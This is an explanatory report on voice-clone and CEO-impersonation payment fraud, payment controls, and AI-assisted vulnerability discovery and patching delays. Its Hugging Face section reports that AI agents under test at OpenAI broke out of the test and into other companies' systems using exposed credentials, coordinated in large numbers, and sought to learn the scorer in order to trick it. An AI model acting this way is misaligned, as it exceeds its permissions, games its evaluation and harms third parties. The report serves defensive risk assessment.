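| 1,000,000 calls, 100 frauds | 0.1% | about 1,000 | 95 | 9% |
| 10,000 payment requests, 100 frauds | 2% | 198 | 95 | 32% |

The second row uses the false-positive rate of the Podonos winners, and more than nine in ten alarms would still be false. The third row uses the same detector as the first, but assumes that the company screens only calls that ask for a payment and that all the frauds are among them. About one alarm in three would then be real.

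If the plumbing wholesaler took 200 calls a week, a 2% false-positive rate would mean about four false alarms a week, possibly for years before anyone called using a cloned voice. Screening only payment requests would be easier to manage, but a firm that already calls back to confirm each request would gain little from the detector.

Even if a tool could always tell AI voices from human ones, it would sometimes be wrong about fraud. A delivery company might use an AI voice for an honest reminder, and Lavan and colleagues mention that people who have lost the ability to speak can use a clone of their own voice. A fraudster who poses as a new employee of a supplier doesn't need to clone anyone's voice.

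### Watermarks and caller authentication

A watermark is a signal that a voice generator hides in its output so that software can recognise the audio as AI-generated. Finding a watermark is good evidence that a particular kind of generator produced the recording, but its absence proves very little. Barrington and colleagues expect scammers to move to services that do not add watermarks. Someone who runs an open-weight model may be able to switch the watermark off. Voice-cloning companies can also check their customers, but scammers can avoid those checks in the same ways.

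Watermarks can also cause errors in other detectors. In *The Watermark Shortcut* (2026), adding watermarks to genuine English speech raised a commercial detector's false-positive rate from about 4% to 13%. The detector had apparently learned to treat watermarks as a sign of fake speech, because many of the fakes in its training data contained them. Someone could therefore make a genuine recording look fake by adding a watermark.

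Caller authentication checks the phone number, not the voice. In the US system, STIR/SHAKEN, the caller's phone company adds a digital signature stating how confident it is that the caller may use the displayed number, and the receiving company checks that signature. This makes it harder for a stranger to display the chief executive's number, but it doesn't show who is speaking. A fraudster could still pass by taking over the executive's phone account, or by calling from a legitimately registered number and claiming to have borrowed a phone. Signatures can also get lost when a call passes through older networks.

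The call-signing system depends on the first phone company to check that the caller has the right to use the displayed number. In January 2024, calls in a cloned voice of President Biden told New Hampshire voters not to vote in the state's primary. Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, had signed them with the highest level of confidence, even though the displayed number belonged to someone uninvolved. Barrington and colleagues report that Lingo was fined $1 million.

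## Fraud cases and payment records: what checks and delays stop

On 5 November 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan announced charges against three men whom they accuse of impersonating executives and lawyers, partly with AI, to take about $129 million from companies around the world. Prosecutors allege that in one attempt, an employee of a New York investment bank believed the story and authorised a transfer, but the bank's back office stopped it.

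No court has ruled on these allegations. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026), police in Spain and the United Kingdom arrested the men between June and September, and US extradition requests are pending. Lawyers for two of them did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, according to its report published by ABC News, *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026).

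### The attempt on a New York investment bank

Prosecutors say that the group usually approached people in accounts departments. It would email them in the chief executive's name to ask for help with a confidential transaction, and might follow up with a phone or video call in which AI imitated the executive's voice or face. The fake executive would then refer the employee to a lawyer at a large firm, whom the group also impersonated, for instructions on where to send the money.

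*Deepfakes Don't Wire Money*, a blog post by Brinsa that quotes the indictment, gives the fullest public account of the New York attempt. On 8 October 2024, the employee received an email, apparently from the chief executive, about a deal. It came through an electronic signature service with a confidentiality agreement attached, and it named an outside lawyer to contact about a compliance call later that day.

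Each of these details made the request harder to check. The signature service made it look like routine paperwork, and the agreement gave the employee a reason not to mention it to colleagues. The lawyer seemed to offer independent confirmation. According to the indictment, the group generally used the names of real lawyers at real firms, so an employee who looked up the name would probably have found a real profile. But the profile would have shown only that the lawyer existed, and anyone who used the contact details in the email would have reached the fraudsters.

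The employee then authorised a transfer of about $2.85 million, but the bank's operations department stopped it at the last moment, as Edelson (2026) also reports in *Fake CEOs, stolen millions*. Brinsa notes that the indictment does not explain why. The back office may have had a rule about new payees, which would be friction, or someone there may have found the payment odd, which would be detection by a second person. In either case, someone outside the conversation could stop the payment after the employee had authorised it.

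Neither Brinsa nor Edelson mentions a cloned voice in this attempt. An email and a person posing as the lawyer may have been enough to convince the employee, so a tool that screened calls for synthetic speech might have flagged nothing.

A month later, prosecutors say, the same method cost a bank in Rhode Island about $2.68 million. The public accounts do not describe that bank's procedures, so it is unclear whether it lacked the check that worked in New York or had a similar one that failed.

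### Arup and Ferrari

Arup, a British design firm, lost HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) through its Hong Kong office in a fraud reported to the police in late January 2024. According to the Hong Kong government, which did not name the company, someone posing as the chief financial officer at head office in Britain emailed an employee, inviting him to a group video conference about confidential transactions.

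Prakash (2024) reports in *A deepfake ‘CFO’ tricked the British design firm* that the employee had doubts at first but put them aside and made 15 transfers. He discovered the fraud about a week after the first contact, when he checked with head office. He could have made that check before sending the money. An Arup spokesperson confirmed that the fraudsters used fake voices and images, and said that they had not compromised any of the firm's internal systems.

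Police concluded that the group meeting was a recording, although people often describe this case as a live conversation with deepfakes. China Daily (2024) reports that the fraudsters made the recording from publicly available video, and that there was no real interaction with the employee. They sent later instructions through a messaging app. According to The Standard's *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million*, the "chief financial officer" spent most of the meeting giving instructions and then ended it in a hurry. A recording cannot answer questions, so asking a simple one during the meeting might have exposed the fake. This check would be less useful against today's tools, which can alter a voice during a live conversation.

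The 15 transfers averaged about HK$13.3 million and went to five local bank accounts. If someone had contacted head office after the first, the loss might have been about a fifteenth as large. It isn't clear from public reports whether anyone else at Arup had to approve the payments, or whether a bank questioned them.

Ferrari, the Italian carmaker, lost nothing in a similar attempt in July 2024. *Ferrari exec foils deepfake attempt by asking the scammer a question* (Lepido, 2024) describes WhatsApp messages to an executive that appeared to be from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, but came from an unfamiliar number. They mentioned a big acquisition, a confidentiality agreement and the need for discretion. In a phone call, a voice with Vigna's southern Italian accent gave confidentiality as the reason for the different number and asked for help with a currency transaction.

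The executive became suspicious and noticed slightly mechanical intonations. He told the caller he needed to identify him and asked for the title of a book that Vigna had recommended a few days earlier. The caller hung up. Lepido's account relies on unnamed people familiar with the episode, and Ferrari declined to comment.

| Case | Reason given for secrecy | Check | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
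| New York bank, October 2024 (alleged) | A deal covered by a confidentiality agreement | The back office stopped a transfer that the employee had authorised | The bank kept about $2.85 million |
| Arup, January 2024 | Confidential transactions | The employee contacted head office after 15 transfers | Arup lost HK$200 million |
| Ferrari, July 2024 | An acquisition and a confidentiality agreement | The executive asked a personal question | Ferrari made no payment |

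MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Ferrari Hit the Brakes on a Deepfake CEO* credits the "simple test" with preventing a major loss. The test was a good question, but it is a weaker model for other firms than it looks because it depended on detection: the executive asked it only because he was already suspicious. Arup's employee was also suspicious at first, but was later persuaded. The question also relied on a recent private conversation with the chief executive, which a bookkeeper may not have had, and a fraudster who had been reading the executive's messages might have known the answer. A firm that requires a call-back for every such request doesn't have to rely on its staff being suspicious or quick-witted.

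### How the payment checks work

We can use the three cases to ask what each check would have needed to work, but they don't show how often a particular check succeeds.

At Ferrari, a call-back to the number on file would have reached the real Vigna. But a call-back fails if a fraudster has already changed that number. A fraudster can ask the plumbing wholesaler to update a supplier's phone number, then send the new bank details a week later, so a change of phone number needs a check as well.

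Dual approval depends on the second approver judging the request independently. Suppose a convincing request fools each of two approvers 30% of the time. It fools both in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of cases if they judge it independently, but in 30% if the second simply trusts the first. The real figure is probably somewhere in between. The second approver should therefore have to do something different from the first, such as confirming the account details with the recipient. The fake lawyer in the alleged scheme undermines this control by providing a second opinion that comes from the fraudsters.

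A payee-name check compares the name the payer enters with the name on the receiving account. The payer's bank sends the name and account number to the receiving bank, which reports whether they match. The check works well against the wholesaler's fraudulent invoice, because the bookkeeper would enter the supplier's name and the account would probably belong to someone else. It is much weaker against an invented acquisition. The employee does not already know who should receive the money, so the fake lawyer can give the real name on the fraudsters' account.

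A payment hold is of little use unless someone checks the payment during it. Arup's employee took about a week to contact head office, so a one-day hold on every transfer would have delayed most of the loss without preventing it. As a rough illustration, suppose the transfers were equal in size and spread evenly over seven days, and the fraud came to light on the last day. A two-day hold would then have saved about two-sevenths of the money, or HK$57 million. A call to head office during the first hold could have saved nearly all of it.

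The last step is recall, in which the payer's bank asks the receiving bank to freeze or return a transfer that has already gone. This works only if the money is still there. Prosecutors say that the group in the $129 million case used accounts in nine countries and converted the proceeds into cryptocurrency. A firm that discovers such a fraud in the evening may already be too late, and each further account or border can add another institution to contact. The Justice Department's release does not say whether any money has been recovered, according to a blog summary of it, Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026).

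The order of these controls matters because a check before payment can protect all of the money, while a recall may recover only part of it. A sensible minimum for the wholesaler would be a call-back for any new or changed account, with a second person confirming that the call took place. Its bank could add name checks and holds, and might also stop a payment that looks unusual for the firm, but it can't easily tell whether the chief executive is really buying another company.

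### What the checks cost

Delays will mostly hold up honest payments. Suppose the wholesaler makes 400 payments a month, eight of them to new or changed accounts. A call-back takes 15 minutes of staff time at $40 an hour and would stop 80% of the frauds that would otherwise succeed. Each successful fraud costs $50,000. All these figures are illustrative.

| Rule | Calls a year | Staff time | Annual cost | Frauds a year needed to break even |
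| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Call back for new or changed accounts | 96 | 24 hours | $960 | 0.024, or one in about 42 years |
| Call back for every payment | 4,800 | 1,200 hours | $48,000 | 1.2 |

The break-even figure is the annual cost of the check divided by the $40,000 it saves per fraud (0.8 × $50,000). The targeted rule is worth having even if the firm expects only one successful fraud in 40 years. Checking every payment would take more than half a full-time job, and most calls would go to suppliers whose details had not changed. A firm that tried this would probably soon stop making the calls properly.

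The direct cost of holding a payment is usually small. At 6% interest, delaying $50,000 by a day costs about $8. A missed deadline can cost far more, for instance if a supplier withholds goods that a customer needs that afternoon. The wholesaler could reduce this risk by setting up new payees early, so the check finishes before the first invoice is due. It cannot do that for genuine emergencies, and a rule that ignores them will encourage people to bypass it.

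Exceptions are the hardest drawback of payment checks to measure. Suppose a call-back stops 95% of frauds when staff carry it out, and they skip it for 5% of ordinary payments. If they skipped it equally often for fraudulent requests, it would stop 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, of frauds. But fraudsters create the conditions in which people skip checks. If staff skipped the call for 60% of requests that seemed urgent, secret and from someone senior, it would stop only 0.4 × 0.95, or 38%, of the frauds that used such requests. An auditor who sampled ordinary payments would see 95% compliance and could easily miss the problem.

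A better audit would look at payments senior people rushed through and what happened to the employees who tried to slow them down. The firm could also test the rule by having the chief executive make an urgent request without warning, although it would need to make sure no real payment went out.

### What loss figures and case reports leave out

Payment records could in principle show which checks work. A bank could count the payments it held, how many of those payments customers then cancelled, how many went ahead and later proved fraudulent, and how much money came back after a recall. Total losses are much less informative because they exclude the attempts that a check stopped.

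Hong Kong police recorded HK$3.6 billion in losses from technology crime in the first seven months of 2025, 18% more than a year earlier, even though the number of cases fell, according to Kong's *Hong Kong records HK$3.6 billion in cybercrime losses*. The average loss per case therefore rose by more than 18%. The report's explanation, that criminals had become better at using AI to find valuable targets, is possible, but a few very large cases could have a similar effect. A single loss the size of Arup's would make up almost 6% of the seven-month total.

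Other Hong Kong figures are mixed. The Hong Kong government's *Stepping up efforts to combat fraud* reports 20,760 deception cases in the first half of 2025, up 4.3%. These made up about 48% of all recorded crime. Police recorded 11,565 technology crimes from January to May 2026, 13.9% fewer than a year earlier, according to a paper for the Hong Kong Legislative Council (2026). Yet the city's computer emergency centre handled 14.2% more phishing incidents in the year to May 2026. Better payment checks could help explain why technology crime fell while phishing rose. But the two bodies count different things over different periods, and victims may have reported fewer crimes.

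By April 2026, an FBI operation against cryptocurrency investment fraud had alerted nearly 9,000 victims and helped to prevent an estimated $562 million in losses, or about $62,000 per person, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Crypto scam networks targeting Americans dismantled in global sting, 270+ arrested*. This suggests that an outside warning can help people who are already being deceived. However, the official estimate depends on how much the victims would have gone on to pay without the warning, which nobody can observe, and it covers individuals' investments, not company payments.

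Case reports have a different bias because they leave out many losses, and the prosecutors' figures in the $129 million case are a rare indication of how much is missing. The Associated Press reports that the group allegedly targeted thousands of companies, but the Justice Department's release itemises only six losses. Bot Mutiny adds these up to about $31.9 million, so roughly three-quarters of the alleged total has no public breakdown.

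The six losses average $5.3 million. If the other victims lost similar amounts, there would be about 24 victims among the 2,000 targets, a success rate of 1.2%. An average loss of $1 million is also plausible, because prosecutors may have picked out the larger cases, and would imply 129 victims and a success rate of 6.5%. Under both assumptions more than 90% of attempts failed, but the public accounts describe only one failure in any detail. The others may have ended at a spam filter, an employee who ignored the email, a call-back or a bank. Knowing how many failed at each point would be better evidence of which defences work than the six losses are.

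Firms may keep quiet about losses as well as foiled attempts. Earlier reports of the Hong Kong fraud did not identify Arup as the victim. Ferrari's experience became public because people spoke anonymously to a journalist. The attempts that reach the news are therefore likely to involve famous companies, large sums or a good story, such as a fraud stopped by a clever question about a book rather than by a routine call-back.

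The role of AI is often uncertain too. Arup confirmed that fake voices and images were used, so its case is fairly strong evidence of AI use. At Ferrari, the conclusion that the voice was a deepfake seems to rest on what the executive heard. In the $129 million case, prosecutors allege that the group used AI, but Bot Mutiny notes that their release does not identify the tools or explain how the imitation worked. Without the software or a recording, investigators may struggle to tell a voice clone from a skilled human mimic.

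Official counts of deepfake cases are also small. In 2024, Hong Kong's security chief told legislators of only three cases since the previous year, according to The Standard's *Hong Kong sees three deepfake video scams since last year*. Police found one of them, which concerned online loan applications, through their own investigation. The count includes only cases that police had detected and classified as deepfakes, so the real number was probably higher, but it does not support the idea that most payment fraud involved deepfakes.

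Impersonating an executive is also an old method. Fox News' *Israel says con men stole millions from global companies* describes an earlier case in which callers allegedly posed as senior executives of European companies. It reports that the "Fake-CEO scam" was believed to have cost companies $1.8 billion in two years. In another case, the U.S. Department of Justice accused a man of taking more than $1 million by impersonating the leaders of two US investment firms between 2021 and 2023. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) also reported a larger case of the same kind as the $129 million one, with 25 defendants convicted over a $215 million email payment fraud that had more than 1,000 victims.

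This history helps the case for friction, because payment checks that stopped human impersonators should mostly still work against cloned voices.

### When checking looks like disloyalty

A call-back requires employees only to notice that money is about to go to a new account. The New York employee did not need to recognise an impostor for the bank to keep its money, and Arup's employee could have rung head office while still believing the video meeting was real.

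Fraudsters therefore have a reason to undermine the check. In the $129 million case, prosecutors say one defendant kept a handwritten script called "Lawyer Call", meant to persuade employees not to discuss the matter with colleagues (Woollacott, 2026, *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys*). Brinsa quotes a further part, in which the lawyer would explain that confidentiality mattered for legal reasons because the company being acquired was publicly listed, and would mention insider trading. An employee could then believe that asking a colleague was illegal.

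The script also covered employees who asked whether anyone else had signed a confidentiality agreement. The lawyer would say that the chief executive had expected this question and that the answer was "not yet". This left the employee with nobody to consult and made it look as if the boss had already dealt with the question. Whoever messaged Ferrari's executive used a similar tactic, telling him that Italy's market regulator and the Milan stock exchange already knew about the deal.

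These stories work because they resemble real business. Companies negotiate acquisitions in secret, and insider trading laws restrict who may know about them. A rule that employees must discuss every unusual payment openly would be unworkable, and a fraudster could easily explain why this deal was an exception.

A firm can keep the reason for a payment secret and still check the payment, because the person who confirms a new account needs to know the recipient, the amount and who authorised it, but not why the firm is paying. The wholesaler could name two people who may check any payment, including a confidential one, and state in writing that no confidentiality agreement overrides the check. If a caller then tells the bookkeeper not to speak to either of them, she has a clear reason to stop without deciding whether the voice is real.

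She also needs to know that she won't get into trouble for holding a transfer. Brinsa argues that a company should back an employee who does this even if the caller turns out to be the real boss. Backing her is probably harder than writing the rule, especially in a firm of sixty people where the chief executive can walk over to the accounts desk. If he has had payments rushed through before and complained about delays, an impostor who does the same will sound like him.

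## Automated vulnerability discovery: capability tests, incidents and patching records

A call-back rule does not protect the plumbing wholesaler from the flaw in its ordering website, because an attacker can exploit the flaw without deceiving anyone. The firm's safety depends on who finds the flaw first, how soon the software's maker fixes it, and how soon someone installs the fix. AI systems can now find flaws cheaply and, in tests, take over whole simulated networks. Organisations took longer to install urgent fixes in 2025 than in 2024.

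### From flaw to installed fix

Most flaws start as a programmer's mistake and may sit unnoticed in the code for years. A researcher who finds one normally reports it privately to the software's maker, who writes and publishes a patch, whereas an attacker would keep it secret and use it. Security specialists call a flaw a zero-day if attackers exploit it before a patch exists.

| Step | Who acts | What the wholesaler can do |
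| --- | --- | --- |
| Discovery | A researcher, the maker or an attacker, perhaps using AI | Nothing |
| Disclosure | The finder, who tells the maker | Very little |
| Patch | The maker, or volunteers if the code is open source | Choose software that somebody still maintains |
| Installation | Whoever runs the software | Install the patch, or pay someone to do it promptly |

Publishing a patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to see what was wrong. The danger to organisations that are slow to install the patch can therefore rise on the day it comes out. The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, kept by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, is a public list of flaws that the agency knows attackers have used. Much of the evidence on patching concerns how quickly organisations fix the flaws listed there.

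### What AI systems can find, fix and exploit

The US military research agency DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. Teams had to build systems that used language models to find and patch flaws in real C and Java software without human help, according to *SoK* (2026), an analysis of the contest. The organisers planted flaws so that they could score the results. DARPA reported that the systems found 86% of the planted flaws in the final in August 2025, up from 37% in the semifinal a year earlier.

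DARPA also says that the teams patched 68% of the flaws they identified, but this seems to be a slip. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* reports that the systems found 54 planted flaws in 63 challenges and patched 43. Those 43 are 68% of all the challenges, but 80% of the flaws the systems found. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts 70 known flaws instead of 63, which would mean the systems found 77% and patched 61%. On any of these counts, the systems found most of the flaws and patched most of those they found.

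The average cost of $152 per successful task understates the cost of finding a distinct flaw. A success could be a demonstration of a flaw, a patch or an assessment of a bug report, and more than one team could succeed on the same flaw. The teams spent about $359,000 in total on computing and language models and found 72 distinct flaws, including 18 that nobody had planted. That is about $5,000 per flaw, without counting the work of building the systems. A software company could still afford this, as could a criminal group that expects to extort more than that from a single victim.

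The real flaws are better evidence than the planted ones, because nobody designed them for a contest. Twelve were in Java code and six in C, and the project's maintainers had found one of the six at about the same time. The systems supplied 11 patches, all for Java. Nobody knows how many real flaws they missed. The tools have kept finding flaws since the contest. One of them, FuzzingBrain, has found 62 in 26 projects, according to a daily.dev summary of a post by the Open Source Security Foundation.

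Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, could attack computer systems (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, 2026). The model solved 73% of expert-level puzzles that require breaking into a small system. No model had solved any puzzles at that level before April 2025. It also attempted a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. The model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

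*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and a second, previously unsolved one in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts per version, chance could explain the rise from three to six on the first simulation (p ≈ 0.37). The longer trend is clearer. In November 2025, AISI estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year, and the newest models then exceeded that pace too, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. More capable models have come out since, so the spring results probably understate what AI can do now.

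The simulated networks had no active defenders or security monitoring, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. The results are therefore a poor guide to how a large bank would fare, but may be a better one for the wholesaler, where nobody watches the network between the contractor's visits.

### How fast attackers exploit flaws and organisations patch them

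According to two large annual reports, software flaws are now the most common way for attackers to break in. In Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), 31% of breaches began with an exploited flaw, putting exploitation ahead of stolen credentials for the first time in the report's 19 years. In Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), which draws on the Google-owned firm's own investigations, the figure is 32% of intrusions whose starting point the firm could identify. Exploits have topped Mandiant's list for six years, so the change is less sudden than it looks from Verizon's figures.

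Neither report is good evidence that AI caused these breaches. Verizon says that attackers use AI to exploit known flaws within hours instead of months, but its data predate the latest models. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* gives the data period as November 2024 to October 2025, and blames slow and incomplete patching rather than AI-assisted discovery. Mandiant writes that it does not consider 2025 the year when breaches "were the direct result of AI". The reports are more useful as a baseline for how well organisations were coping before AI-assisted discovery became widespread.

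In 2025, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on their systems that were listed in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, down from 38% in 2024, according to figures from Verizon's report on CISO Platform. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. The median organisation had 16 such flaws to fix, up from 11.

A typical organisation may have fully fixed about four flaws in each year (38% of 11 in 2024 and 26% of 16 in 2025), while its list of flaws grew by almost half. This is only an approximation, because it multiplies a median by an overall share, but data from the security company Qualys are consistent with it.

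*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes more than a billion patching records that Qualys supplied to Verizon. The records count each KEV flaw on each machine as a separate instance. Instances grew from 295.8 million in 2024 to 527.3 million in 2025, and the share still open after 28 days rose from 27% to 35%. But the median time from detecting an instance to closing it stayed at nine days. Verizon's figure of 43 days is much longer, presumably because an organisation has not fully fixed a flaw until it has dealt with every affected machine, including those that are hard to patch.

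Abbasi concludes that neither more staff nor better manual processes can close the gap, and that organisations need automated patching. Qualys sells automated patching products, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Its figures also come from organisations that already scan for flaws, and a firm that doesn't scan may never learn of its flaws.

Attackers have become much faster at exploiting vulnerabilities. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that Google's threat researchers put the average time from a patch to the first exploitation at 63 days in 2018. The latest estimate, according to Positive Technologies' *M‑Trends 2026 report* (2026), is that exploitation begins an average of seven days before the patch.

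### Calculating the exposure window

The exposure window is the time during which attackers can exploit a flaw that an organisation has not yet fixed:

exposure window = time to patch − time to exploit

If both times are measured from the release of the patch, Verizon's median of 43 days and Mandiant's average of −7 days are 50 days apart. The table shows how this gap changes under other assumptions.

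| Assumption | Time to patch (days) | Time to exploit (days) | Exposure window (days) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patching as in 2025, exploitation as in 2018 | 43 | 63 | None (20 days to spare) |
| Patching as in 2024, exploitation as in 2025 | 32 | −7 | 39 |
| Both as in 2025 | 43 | −7 | 50 |
| Patch installed within three days | 3 | −7 | 10 |
| Patch installed the same day | 0 | −7 | 7 |

A firm that took 43 days to patch a vulnerability would have finished almost three weeks before the average attacker exploited it in 2018. At the same speed, it is exposed to the average attacker of 2025 for seven weeks.

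The 50 days are a rough estimate. The time to exploit is a mean, and a few flaws that attackers used secretly for months could lower it by a lot, so the window for a typical exploited flaw may be shorter. The mean also covers only flaws that attackers exploited. But Verizon may count its 43 days from when a flaw enters the KEV catalogue or when a scanner detects it, which can be later than the patch's release, and that would make the real window longer.

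Fast patching still helps when the time to exploit is negative, because most of the 50-day window comes after the patch and many attackers start then too. Mandiant saw at least four groups that had probably exploited a flaw in SAP's business software before the patch came out in April 2025, and six more that started afterwards. For a Microsoft SharePoint flaw, Help Net Security reports at least two groups before the patch and three after. Prompt patching would have kept out the nine later groups, but not the six earlier ones.

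The wholesaler's contractor could patch in much less than 43 days without working faster. If he comes every Thursday and installs whatever is waiting, a patch released on a random day waits three days on average and six at most. For the worst flaws, the firm could pay him to come in or log in remotely on the day the patch is released. The greater risk is that nobody has told him he is responsible for the ordering software.

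### Whether defenders benefit first

There is a good argument that automated discovery favours defenders. A software maker can run the tools on its own code before release, when attackers have not seen it. Each flaw it fixes is gone from every later copy, so attackers have to keep finding new ones. The AI Cyber Challenge systems could also write patches, in 45 minutes on average.

But a patch gives no protection until it is installed, and organisations take a median of 43 days to fully install one, about 1,400 times as long as the contest systems took to write one. Faster discovery does not shorten this step and could lengthen it, because every extra patch joins the same queue. In 2025, organisations patched 63.7 million instances of flaws before CISA listed them as exploited, 30% more than in 2024. But the total workload grew by 78%, so the share patched before listing fell from 16.6% to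 12.1%.

A tool can produce a bug report in minutes, but a maintainer then has to work out whether the flaw is real, whether someone has already reported it and whether the suggested fix breaks anything else. If a volunteer project received 100 reports a week and each took half an hour to check, that would take 50 hours, even if only five were useful. The developers of cURL, a widely used data-transfer tool, closed their bug-reporting programme, and HackerOne's Internet Bug Bounty also closed. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* attributes both closures to more reports than people could handle. The AI Cyber Challenge spared maintainers some of this work by having two security organisations verify the real flaws and manage their disclosure, a service that most volunteer projects cannot afford.

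How much defenders benefit depends on who installs the fix. If the maker also runs the software, as with a hosted web shop, it can find a flaw, patch it and update every customer in one day. If customers install patches themselves, attackers can use each newly discovered flaw against those who are slow to patch. The wholesaler could benefit by moving its ordering site to a hosted service. It would then depend on the host's security, which is a real drawback, since Verizon reports that 48% of breaches now involve a third party.

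### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym went beyond the test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No criminal or hostile state had told them to. This would count as a control incident under the US agencies' guide to incident response, and the victim was another company.

The intrusion looked to Hugging Face like the work of an unusually busy attacker. The agents first ran commands on its systems on Saturday 11 July. In under 13 hours they went from a foothold on one part of the system to administrator-level access across several groups of machines, according to OpenAI's August technical report. They also copied four private code repositories. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that Hugging Face later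 reconstructed about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. About two-thirds of these took place on the Saturday and Sunday, when most companies have the fewest people watching, based on the daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

Hugging Face used language models to sort its security alerts, and the models flagged the intrusion within a few days by connecting several weak signals. This was faster than Mandiant's median of 14 days, but the agents had already spread widely. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face's published explanation that the attack was hard to follow because there was no single clever exploit and the successful path was hidden among thousands of failed ones.

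The damage was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the intruder reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. According to Constellation Research, the only customer-facing data affected were five datasets with solutions to hacking exercises. Hugging Face still had to rebuild machines, replace credentials, hire forensic specialists and report the intrusion to the police.

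It did all this without knowing who was responsible:

| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 11–13 July | The agents are active inside Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in, not knowing whose AI was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI leads it to investigate its own agents |
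| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible |

OpenAI's alert on 19 July came three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion and almost a week after it ended. Hugging Face contained the damage through its own detection and response, rather than through any monitoring by OpenAI.

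The accounts differ on why the agents joined the attack. OpenAI (2026) said in its July statement that they were after solutions to the test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, read agents' transcripts at OpenAI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored so that they could trick the scorer. This account of the motive is probably the better one, since it rests on the agents' recorded reasoning. The investigation also found that about 1,200 agents had been communicating and about 700 had joined the attack. It did not examine how far the compromise went, so the figures on damage come from the two companies.

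The motive affects who should expect such an incident, though not what Hugging Face had to repair. Criminals pick victims who have money, whereas these agents picked Hugging Face because it seemed to hold something useful for a test, and picked other victims for convenience. OpenAI found that they had used publicly exposed login details to get into one account on each of four other services. They also launched the attack from an application they had taken over, which a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had left open to the internet without a login. Modal's own platform was unharmed. The wholesaler has no data that would help an agent with a test, but it could have an exposed password or a forgotten web page.

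Hugging Face first sent the attack records to commercial AI models, which refused much of the work because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. OpenAI has since given Hugging Face vetted access to cyber-capable models. Hugging Face recommends having a suitable model ready before an incident. A firm the size of the wholesaler could more realistically ask the incident-response company it would call whether that company has one.

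The Hugging Face incident was a single case, and it was unusual because the company processes files from strangers as part of its business and the agents ran with reduced safeguards. But it somewhat reduces the main doubt about AISI's simulations, which is that they had no defenders. Hugging Face had a security team and automated detection, and the agents still got a long way before anyone stopped them.

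### Inventories, barriers and replaceable keys

An expert panel at SANS, a security training organisation, disagreed about how much difference the break-in makes but concluded that none of the techniques was new. If so, ordinary controls should still work, provided they are as fast as the attackers. The evidence for these controls comes mostly from investigations and from reasoning about how they work, because none of these sources compares similar organisations with and without each control.

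An asset inventory is the cheapest first step. Mandiant's investigators found that missing inventories made it harder to tell whether attackers had compromised network devices such as routers and firewalls. Organisations leave many of these devices out of their patching. Mandiant recommends scanning for unrecorded devices and checking every machine for flaws at least twice a month. The wholesaler's inventory could fit on one page, listing the ordering software, the router and anything else reachable from the internet, with the name of the person who updates each. The firm's list of AI systems is empty, but this inventory would show where another party's AI could get in.

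The numbers support emergency patching most strongly, because the firm controls 43 days of the 50-day window. The rule could set a three-day deadline for any flaw in the KEV catalogue that affects an internet-facing system. Applying that deadline to every patch would be a mistake, because the contractor would spend his Thursdays on harmless flaws and a rushed update could take the ordering site down.

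Segmentation limits where an intruder can go next, so it helps where patching can't, as with a zero-day or a flaw in an organisation's own code like the one at Hugging Face. Mandiant advises strictly isolating internet-facing web servers and keeping backups separate from everything else, since ransomware gangs now try to destroy them. At the wholesaler, someone who breaks into the ordering site should not be able to reach the accounts computers.

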